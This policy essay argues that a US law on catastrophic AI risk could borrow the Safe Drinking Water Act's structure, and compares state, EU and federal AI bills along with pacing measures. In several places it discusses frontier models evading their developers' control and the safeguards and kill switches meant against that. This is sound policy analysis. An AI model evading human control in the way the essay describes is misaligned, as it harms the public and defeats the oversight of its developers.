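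## What an AI law built this way would contain

Congress could write a law on catastrophic AI risk with the same parts as the Safe Drinking Water Act: a nonbinding goal, a binding limit as close to that goal as is feasible, and required safeguards where nobody can measure the risk. None of the three main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 follows this design, so the law below is hypothetical.

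### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic AI risk is the risk that an AI system will help to kill or injure many people, or to destroy property on a very large scale. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful ("frontier") AI models, puts numbers on this. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

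- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If an AI law with a goal of zero covered only "material" risks, a developer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance of an engineered pandemic fell outside the law altogether. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar threshold for drinking water in 1987, when it refused to make EPA prove a "significant risk" before regulating a carcinogen. Congress could avoid the problem by defining only the catastrophe when it sets out what the law covers, and considering the size of the risk when it sets the limit.

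The words "single incident" also narrow California's law. If a model carried out ten separate cyberattacks that each caused $200 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but none of the attacks would reach the law's threshold. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, has no single-incident test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so it might cover the ten attacks.

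Congress would also have to decide who lists the harms. Its own list of 83 contaminants led to most of today's drinking water rules, while the procedure that lets EPA choose which contaminants to regulate has produced limits for six in thirty years. This record is a reason for Congress to name California's three kinds of incident in the statute, set a deadline for each rule, and let the regulator add other harms.

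### The goal, the limit and the safeguards

Congress could set a goal of zero AI catastrophes without relying on anything like EPA's no-threshold assumption, because even one engineered pandemic is harmful. If Congress wrote zero into the statute, nobody could use new evidence to overturn the goal, as chlorine producers did with the zero goal for chloroform. No developer would have to meet the goal, but the regulator would have to set binding rules as close to it as feasible.

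A binding limit could be a probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given developer contributes to a catastrophe. With five developers at that limit, the combined chance would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, or 1% over 20 years. The regulator would therefore have to choose an acceptable total and divide it among developers, much as EPA lets drinking water account for only part of a person's safe daily dose of a contaminant.

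Checking compliance would be much harder, because ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that developers were complying. If all five developers just met the limit, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99.5%. If each exceeded it a hundredfold, the chance would still be about 60%.

The regulator could instead limit something it can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model, or how often the model answers dangerous requests in tests. Water suppliers similarly measure the water's cloudiness because they can't count *Cryptosporidium* directly. Such substitute measurements are useful only if they track the real risk.

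Where the regulator can't measure the risk well enough, the law would require safeguards, as EPA requires treatment techniques. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, takes this approach for a single safeguard. It would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A duty to use the best available safeguards would be broader, and its requirements would change as developers invented better protections.

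### Finding the best available safeguards

For this duty to work, the regulator would have to publish a finding for each harm. The best safeguard would be the one that reduced the risk most in realistic tests, including tests by people trying to defeat it. It would count as available only if it had worked in a product with real users, just as EPA has to consider how well a water treatment works in the field.

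An AI regulator would face a problem with availability that EPA seldom does. A water supplier can buy carbon filters from many vendors, but an AI developer may have built its best safeguard itself and kept the details secret. The regulator could set a performance standard that matched the safeguard's results and let competitors find their own way to meet it. Congress could instead require the developer to license the safeguard.

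Congress could also set a minimum for how effective safeguards must be, as it did for drinking water by declaring activated carbon feasible for controlling synthetic organic chemicals. An AI law might name one proven safeguard and forbid the regulator to call anything less effective the best available.

EPA judges cost by what large water systems can afford, and an AI regulator could similarly set how strict its rules are by what the largest developers can afford. California and New York already use developer size for a different purpose, which is to decide who has extra duties. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that both states put these duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

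### Small developers, reviews and weaker rules

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, does not cover small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said this would let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

Relief for a small AI company is harder to justify than relief for a small town. When a village of 400 gets a variance, at most 400 people drink the worse water, but a small company's model could help someone start a pandemic that kills millions. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Relief should therefore depend on what the model can do as well as on what the company can afford.

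EPA reviews its rules every six years, which would be far too slow for AI. SB 53 already requires yearly reviews. Large developers must review their safety frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risk, and a state agency must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

SB 53 has no equivalent of the anti-backsliding clause for these frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework, even to weaken it, must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law modeled on the Safe Drinking Water Act would have a regulator, rather than the developer, decide the level of protection, and would bar the regulator from reducing it.

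### Three model clauses

The central provisions could be short:

The law would set a safety goal for each covered harm that no frontier model contributes to it. This goal would impose no duty on developers. The regulator would have to limit the risk of each harm to a level as close to the goal as is feasible. If the regulator found that it could not reliably measure the risk, it would instead have to require the safeguards that reduce the risk as far as is feasible. Safeguards would be feasible if the regulator found, after examining their performance in actual use, that the largest developers could obtain and afford them. The regulator would have to review each requirement at least once a year. Any revision, including a later deadline, would have to maintain or increase the protection that the requirement provides or will provide once it takes effect.

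The second clause follows the drinking water test closely but leaves out the cost-benefit override. The third would settle two disputes from the PFAS rollback by counting a rule as protection from the day the regulator issued it, even before its deadline, and counting a postponed deadline as a weakening. The regulator could still drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless, because dropping it wouldn't reduce anyone's protection.

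### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The regulator would first ask whether the harm is covered. California's definition excludes harm from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. If Congress copied that exception, the regulator would have to test whether the model gives more help than textbooks and search engines do. Assume it does.

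The regulator would next decide whether it can measure the risk. It can count the dangerous test questions the model answers, but it can't count the people who would try to make a weapon or estimate how many would succeed, so it would require safeguards. The figures in this table are invented.

| Safeguards | Dangerous test requests that still get a useful answer | Yearly cost for each developer | Where developers have used them |
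|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | 100 in 1,000 | $1 million | Many public products |
| Refusal training, plus filters on questions and answers | 5 in 1,000 | $20 million | Several public products |
| All of these, plus identity checks for advanced biology | 1 in 1,000 | $60 million | One public product |
| All of these, plus removing dangerous biology from the training data | 0.5 in 1,000 | $80 million | Laboratory tests only |

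The regulator would require refusal training, filters and identity checks. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that it works in a real product. The required measures cost $60 million a year, which is 0.3% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 12% for one that earns $500 million. They are feasible under the second clause because the largest developers can afford them.

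With a cost-benefit override, the result would be less certain. Identity checks cost each developer $40 million a year, or $200 million for five developers. If an engineered pandemic would do $1 trillion in damage, the checks pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 5,000. It would be very hard to show whether they meet that threshold, so the head of the regulator could defend either answer, much as with arsenic.

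The safeguards could also do harm by slowing vaccine research. EPA can change a limit when the treatment would create another health risk, and an AI law would need a similar exception. The regulator might, for example, let laboratories it had vetted use the model without the filters.

A developer could ask to use another method if that method let through no more than 1 in 1,000 requests in the same tests. A company with $50 million in revenue couldn't pay $60 million a year. If its model was too weak to help with a virus, the regulator could excuse the company. Otherwise the company would have to find a cheaper method that worked as well, remove the model's ability to help with dangerous biology, or not release the model.

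A developer with all the required safeguards would comply with the law even if someone later got past them and made a weapon. A developer that left out the required identity checks would break the law even if no one was hurt.

### What existing laws and bills require

The table compares the main AI laws and proposals as of early December 2026. "None reported" means published summaries of a bill describe no such provision.

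| Law or proposal | Status | Safety goal | Risk limit | Safeguard duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | A high level of protection, not zero harm | None | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | None | Each developer sets its own | Use appropriate safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None | Each developer sets its own thresholds | Follow its own published framework |
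| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus any rules from a new state office |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | None reported | None reported | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill announced December 3 | None reported | None reported | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | None reported | The regulator could cap growth in capabilities | Meet safety standards set by the government |

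#### California and New York

In California, the developer in the example could apparently release its virus-capable model with refusal training alone. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework describing how it identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and may not make materially false statements about the risks. But the statute doesn't specify how well any safeguard must work. The developer would comply if its framework treated refusal training as enough and it was honest about that.

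SB 53 requires disclosure and also exposes developers to fines for breaking their own commitments, up to $1 million per violation according to Morrison Foerster. A developer that makes modest commitments therefore faces less risk of a fine than one that makes ambitious commitments. The legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it didn't make such care a general duty.

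New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a safety framework in the same words as SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

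New York does have a regulator that can write rules, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the department's authority "broad". If that authority covers minimum safeguards, New York could move closer to the drinking water design without a new statute.

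Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. All three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act goes further on safeguards by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, not just describe how they approach it. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

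The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, add a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by that standard. Drinking water law also requires an "adequate margin of safety," but EPA applies it to a level with no expected harm, while developers apply theirs to a level of risk they chose. The virus-capable model would need safeguards strong enough to meet its developer's standard, but they wouldn't have to be the best available.

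#### The three proposals in Congress

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, as the Safe Drinking Water Act does.

FRONTIER has changed since July, when its sponsors introduced it with a ban on some new state rules. That first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which suggests a test of acceptable risk rather than a goal of zero. The regulator would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed private verifiers would then have judged whether the largest developers'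 frameworks adequately reduced the risk, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. A verifier could have objected to a framework that relied on refusal training alone. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three.

Under MONITOR, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the developer would need approval before releasing the model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The regulator's criteria would determine whether it approved the model with refusal training alone. A licence requirement gives the regulator a veto but doesn't by itself oblige it to demand the best safeguards.

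SAFE AI comes closest to the second model clause. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. The government could require identity checks for advanced biology, but it could also require only filters if it thought 5 useful answers in 1,000 was safe enough. Under a feasibility test, it would have to require the identity checks too.

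SAFE AI also comes closest to setting a numeric limit. The regulator could require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. If those inputs included computing power, the regulator could check compliance far more easily than it could check a probability of catastrophe. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. This liability would fit a cyberattack that a model launched on its own, but it's less clear that it would cover a model's answer to a terrorist's question.

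One of the draft's sponsors describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states would be free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A bar on weakening the federal standards themselves would be a separate provision.

#### Other proposals for a safeguard duty

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that instead included a duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Courts usually judge whether a company has met such a duty by what a reasonable company would have done. If most developers used filters without identity checks, a developer that did the same could cite that as evidence of reasonable care. Under a best-available-safeguard duty, one competitor's successful use of identity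 checks could be enough to require every developer to adopt them.

In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for part of the drinking water design. They called for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They didn't ask for a goal of zero or say how strict the standards should be.

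The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. The power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. Eighteen months is shorter than the six and a half years EPA can normally take between deciding to regulate a contaminant and enforcing a limit, but Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

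## Whether the design suits catastrophic AI risk

### The case for it

Congress could limit the risk directly by allowing each developer at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that kills a million people. At that limit, each developer would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, and opponents could accuse everyone who voted for the law of approving them. With a zero goal and a feasibility test, Congress would avoid that vote by declaring that no deaths are acceptable and requiring whatever safeguards the largest developers can obtain and afford.

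An AI law with this design would still allow some risk, but nobody would have to state how much. By California's estimate, the risk from PFOA at the federal limit is nearly six times the highest lifetime cancer risk that EPA called safe in 1991. EPA didn't have to defend that risk as acceptable, because it had based the limit on what laboratories could measure. Leaving out the number makes a law easier to pass, but people are then more likely to overlook a large remaining risk.

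According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), anyone who chooses an acceptable level of risk must decide how to weigh AI's benefits against its harms, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The drinking water design settles all three bluntly, since the goal ignores benefits, cost counts only when the largest developers can't afford a safeguard, and the duty is the same whether the chance of disaster is large or small.

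A duty to use the best available safeguard would also tighten as safeguards improved. If one company released a better filter, its competitors would have to match it, whereas a fixed rule would not require them to change.

At present, good safety practices spread among AI developers voluntarily, if at all. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. A legal duty wouldn't depend on recruitment, but it would need deadlines, because EPA has rarely acted on its own duty to tighten limits.

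The regulator could also act before anyone had a reliable estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may release a model. To choose between two biology filters, a regulator only needs to know which one works better, and the answer is the same whether the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Safeguards against different harms are harder to compare. If developers can afford better biology filters or better protection against a model that evades human control, but not both, the regulator needs some idea of which danger is greater.

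### A single irreversible event

A chemical that kills 100 people a year and an AI system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million have the same expected death toll. Over ten years the chemical will kill about 1,000 people. The AI system will most likely kill nobody, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million.

If EPA sets the limit for a chemical too high, the harm builds up slowly, and the agency can tighten the limit at the next review. An AI regulator might discover that its safeguards were too weak only when a catastrophe happened, and a bad enough catastrophe would leave no chance to correct them. EPA also has data on the harm caused by different doses, from studies of rats, Taiwanese villagers and atomic bomb survivors, while nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

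A defender of the design can reply that benzene is the wrong comparison. The *Cryptosporidium* outbreak in Milwaukee was also a single event, and EPA now controls the parasite by requiring treatment, without having to calculate the yearly chance of another outbreak.

That answer deals well with the difficulty of estimating risk, but not with irreversible harm. EPA first regulated Cryptosporidium five years after the Milwaukee outbreak, and Oregon withdrew Portland's variance only after the city found the parasite in its water. Both regulators could correct their rules after a problem appeared, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

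The requirement that a technology must have worked in the field is also a problem. Developers can show that a filter works by using it to block dangerous requests in a public product. But they may need a safeguard against loss of control the first time they train a model that could escape their control, before anyone could test the safeguard on such a model.

### How much risk "feasible" leaves

A feasibility test puts no ceiling on the risk that remains. Suppose five developers install every feasible safeguard, and each still has a 0.5% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

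1 − (1 − yearly chance)^(developers × years)

For five developers over ten years, this is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. Every developer would have complied with the law throughout.

| Yearly chance for each developer | Chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years, with five developers |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 22% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 4.9% |
| 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | 1% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.5% |
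| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 0.005% |

To bring the ten-year figure down to 1%, each developer would have to cut its risk by a factor of 25.

The developers' risks may not be independent. If all five relied on the same filter, one flaw could make it fail for all of them. In the extreme case, where the developers always fail together, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years falls to 4.9%, but any failure would involve all five models. A duty to use the best available safeguard could make shared failures more likely by pushing every developer towards the same one.

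The best argument for leaving out a ceiling is that nobody could enforce one, since even a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that developers had kept the risk below it. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. A company that must keep risk below 0.01% has a strong reason to produce an estimate under that limit, even if the true risk is higher.

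This is a reason not to let developers certify their own numbers, but it doesn't address the main complaint. Even if the regulator itself believed that the remaining risk was 0.5% a year, the model clauses would give it no power to stop a developer that had installed everything feasible.

### Water has to flow, but a model can wait

EPA can't order a city to stop supplying water, so "feasible" has to mean something a supplier can do while still providing water. An AI developer, however, can postpone a model or never build it.

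The companies disagree with some of their critics about whether stopping is realistic. Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than give up that control.

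Both companies have shown that they can delay development. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files needed to copy it.

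Two of the largest developers have now survived a delay or started one, so a regulator could reasonably treat a delay of several weeks as an available safeguard.

It would be much harder to say how long a delay should last, because a company that can tolerate a six-week delay can probably tolerate seven. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow. For legislation, Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

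The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer of a two-week wait almost nothing. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between 12 and 18 months.

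Whether that is enough depends on what developers do with the time. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. A fixed waiting period doesn't ensure this, because it ends whether or not the safety work has succeeded. A rule that bars developers from proceeding until their safeguards pass a test would fit the purpose better.

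Delay also does harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But an exemption for models with medical promise would cover nearly every model, so it would be better to give vetted laboratories early access.

A foreign competitor could also build the model that a US developer had to postpone, a problem cities do not face with drinking water. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports with approval Amodei's argument that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. So competition is a better argument against an indefinite US ban than against a delay of months.

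### Who decides what is best?

Water suppliers buy most of their equipment from companies that profit when EPA tightens a limit. AI developers largely invent their own safeguards, so if the law required them to use the best available safeguards, each new one they invented could add to their legal obligations.

Suppose a new safeguard costs $40 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 4% for a rival with $1 billion. The larger company has a reason to promote the safeguard even if something cheaper would work as well, while the smaller one has a reason to avoid deploying its own promising ideas, because a safeguard doesn't count as available until it has worked in a product.

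The same conflict affects the companies' proposals to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was already ahead when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the rules he prefers could still benefit his company.

Outsiders can reduce the conflict. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with much the same access as employees. Such evaluators could tell a regulator about safeguards that a company had tested and shelved. Universities and specialist firms could also build safeguards, and would have a reason to if a good one became the standard for the whole industry.

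Lawsuits could also help. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, and Mowshowitz agrees. A developer that had decided not to use a cheap and effective safeguard would then have reason to fear a lawsuit. This threat works for ordinary cyberattacks, but much less well for a catastrophe whose damages the company could never pay.

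### The danger of a comforting zero

Downes (2026) comments on OpenAI's essay under the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, and calls its principles a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A zero goal would invite the same complaint, and a law that set a goal of zero catastrophes but allowed a 22% chance of one would deserve harsher criticism.

The drinking water studies don't show that a zero goal makes customers complacent, partly because so few customers remember seeing it. Legislators may be more prone to complacency. After voting for a zero goal, they can tell constituents they have dealt with the problem, and they have less reason to ask how much danger remains.

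A zero goal would still limit a developer's grounds for refusing a safeguard. If the legal test were whether a risk was acceptable, a developer whose risk was 1 in 10,000 could argue that it had done enough and refuse a $5 million filter that would halve the risk. With a goal of zero, it could argue only that the filter wasn't feasible. A goal of one in a billion would have the same effect, so the main advantage of zero is that Congress can agree on it without a calculation.

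Amodei writes that nobody can reduce AI's risks to precisely zero but that the right choices can make them very small. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even the practices Anthropic presents as a model woefully inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right, the law's most comforting part, its promise of the "best available" safeguards, would give false comfort, because those safeguards could still be far from good enough.

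### Three other ways to decide

Other industries often set risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a given harm may be. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

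Because AI risk estimates are so much less reliable, they recommend an indirect approach. A regulator or company would first choose a risk threshold, then trace the ways a model could lead to harm and estimate which abilities would push the risk above it. Those abilities would become capability thresholds, and a developer whose model reached one would have to add safeguards that should bring the risk back down. Developers would then test what the model can do, which is easier than estimating how many people it might kill. Setting the risk threshold in advance would still prevent a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has is acceptable.

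British regulators combine thresholds with a duty to reduce risk. An activity must normally stop if its risk is above the level regulators consider intolerable. Otherwise, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which legally means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

A third option is to prohibit a model until its developer shows that it is safe. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, a supplier may deliver water containing an unregulated contaminant until EPA acts, so the public bears the risk while the agency decides. Under a prohibition, the developer would have to wait instead. OpenAI's proposal would partly do this by requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. But a prohibition needs a standard of proof, and no model could meet a standard of zero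 risk, so somebody would still have to choose an acceptable level of risk.

Two hypothetical AI models show how the rules differ. Model A has every feasible safeguard but still has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Model B's yearly chance is 1 in 20,000, and one more safeguard, costing $100 million a year, would reduce it to 1 in 100,000. In this example, the intolerable level of risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion in damage.

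| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible safeguards | The developer may release it | The developer must add the safeguard |
| Risk threshold alone | No release | The developer may release it as it is |
| "Reasonably practicable" beneath an intolerable level | No release | The developer must probably add the safeguard |
| Prohibition until safety is shown | No release | Depends on the standard of proof |

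The extra safeguard for Model B would prevent an average of $40 million in damage a year, so it costs two and a half times its expected benefit. A simple cost-benefit test would reject it, but the cost is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the safeguard cost $2 billion a year, or 50 times the benefit, the British rule would not require it. A feasibility test might still require it if the largest developers could pay.

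The British approach gives sensible results for both models, but only because the table lists their risks. If Model B's risk were known only to be between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200,000, nobody could tell whether the cost was disproportionate. A feasibility duty doesn't require that calculation. So it makes sense to adopt the British intolerable level and keep the feasibility test for risks below it.

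### What a regulator could measure

A ceiling on risk needs something that a regulator can check, and in November and December 2026 the leading companies argued about what that might be. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability of 1 in 8 every time, its perplexity is 8, and if it improves to 1 in 4, its perplexity falls to 4. In general:

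perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each correct piece. Researchers often use the exponent, which they call the pretraining loss.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

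The main problem is that perplexity doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

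Ivanov estimated this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, and a cap would give companies a reason to work harder on whatever it didn't cover.

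A second difficulty, which Mowshowitz (2026) raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is that companies train on different data and split text into pieces differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. EPA would not base a limit on a test that gave different results in different laboratories. Companies could probably fix this by agreeing on a common text and method. But nobody has been able to predict which abilities appear at which score, so even then a regulator couldn't tell from a perplexity of 4 whether a model could help someone make a virus.

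In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose measuring how companies use their computers. Each company would log its computing work and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example, slowing down means cutting that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that their basic method isn't robust enough against cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

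A company could also relabel its capabilities research as other work, much as some water suppliers chose which homes to test for lead. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but then the company couldn't shift its computers to safety research.

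Anthropic's waiting period is easier to check than either measure, since an auditor would mostly need dates and computer logs. But a company can comply fully without making its next model any safer.

The pacing measures could slow development and give safety researchers time, but a regulator couldn't use any of them to determine whether a developer's risk is 1 in 200 or 1 in 10,000. That supports the decision to require safeguards where nobody can measure the risk. It also means a ceiling would have to rely on tests of dangerous abilities and on expert judgement. The companies' proposals lack some things that drinking water law has. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

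### Changing the design

Congress could answer much of this criticism by amending the model clauses.

| Objection | Change | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe may be irreversible | Let the regulator require safeguards that have passed realistic tests, even if no product uses them yet | A test may miss what a determined attacker would try |
| "Feasible" has no ceiling | Forbid release of a model with specified dangerous abilities unless the developer shows that the remaining risk is below a set level | Risk estimates are poor |
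| A model need not be built | Define safeguards to include delay, restricted access and refusal | Developers in other countries may go ahead |
| Developers create the safeguards | Count safeguards from any source, including unreleased ones, and have outsiders test them | Companies may stop looking for better ones |
| A zero goal may reassure | Publish a yearly estimate of the combined risk from all developers, with a list of better safeguards not yet required | The estimate may be badly wrong |

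When the danger is that a model will escape control, the restriction on delay and refusal should apply to training as well as release, because the model could do harm before any customer used it.

The ceiling is the hardest change to write. Suppose independent evaluators can only estimate a developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe as between 0.01% and 1%. With five such developers, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is between 0.5% and 40%. Under a ceiling of 0.05%, the developer can't release the model if it must show that its risk is lower, but the regulator can't stop the release if it must show that the risk is higher. With evidence this weak, the burden of proof matters more than the exact ceiling. Placing it on the developer would also give the company a reason to pay for research that narrows the range, though outsiders would have to check the results.

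Someone would still have to choose the ceiling, so Congress would lose part of the advantage of never naming an acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that choice. Congress could delegate the choice to them, but a new administration might then appoint a regulator with a very different view of what is tolerable.

The ban on weaker standards would limit such changes, but it could also get in the way of OpenAI's proposal. Altman wants the limits on superintelligence to rise as confidence in safety measures increases, which would be impossible if the ban protected the capability limit itself. The third model clause protects people's safety instead, so the regulator could allow a more capable model if better safeguards made up for the added danger. The regulator would have to use the same poor estimates to show that they did, and a cautious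 regulator might keep an old limit for years after developers had made it unnecessary.
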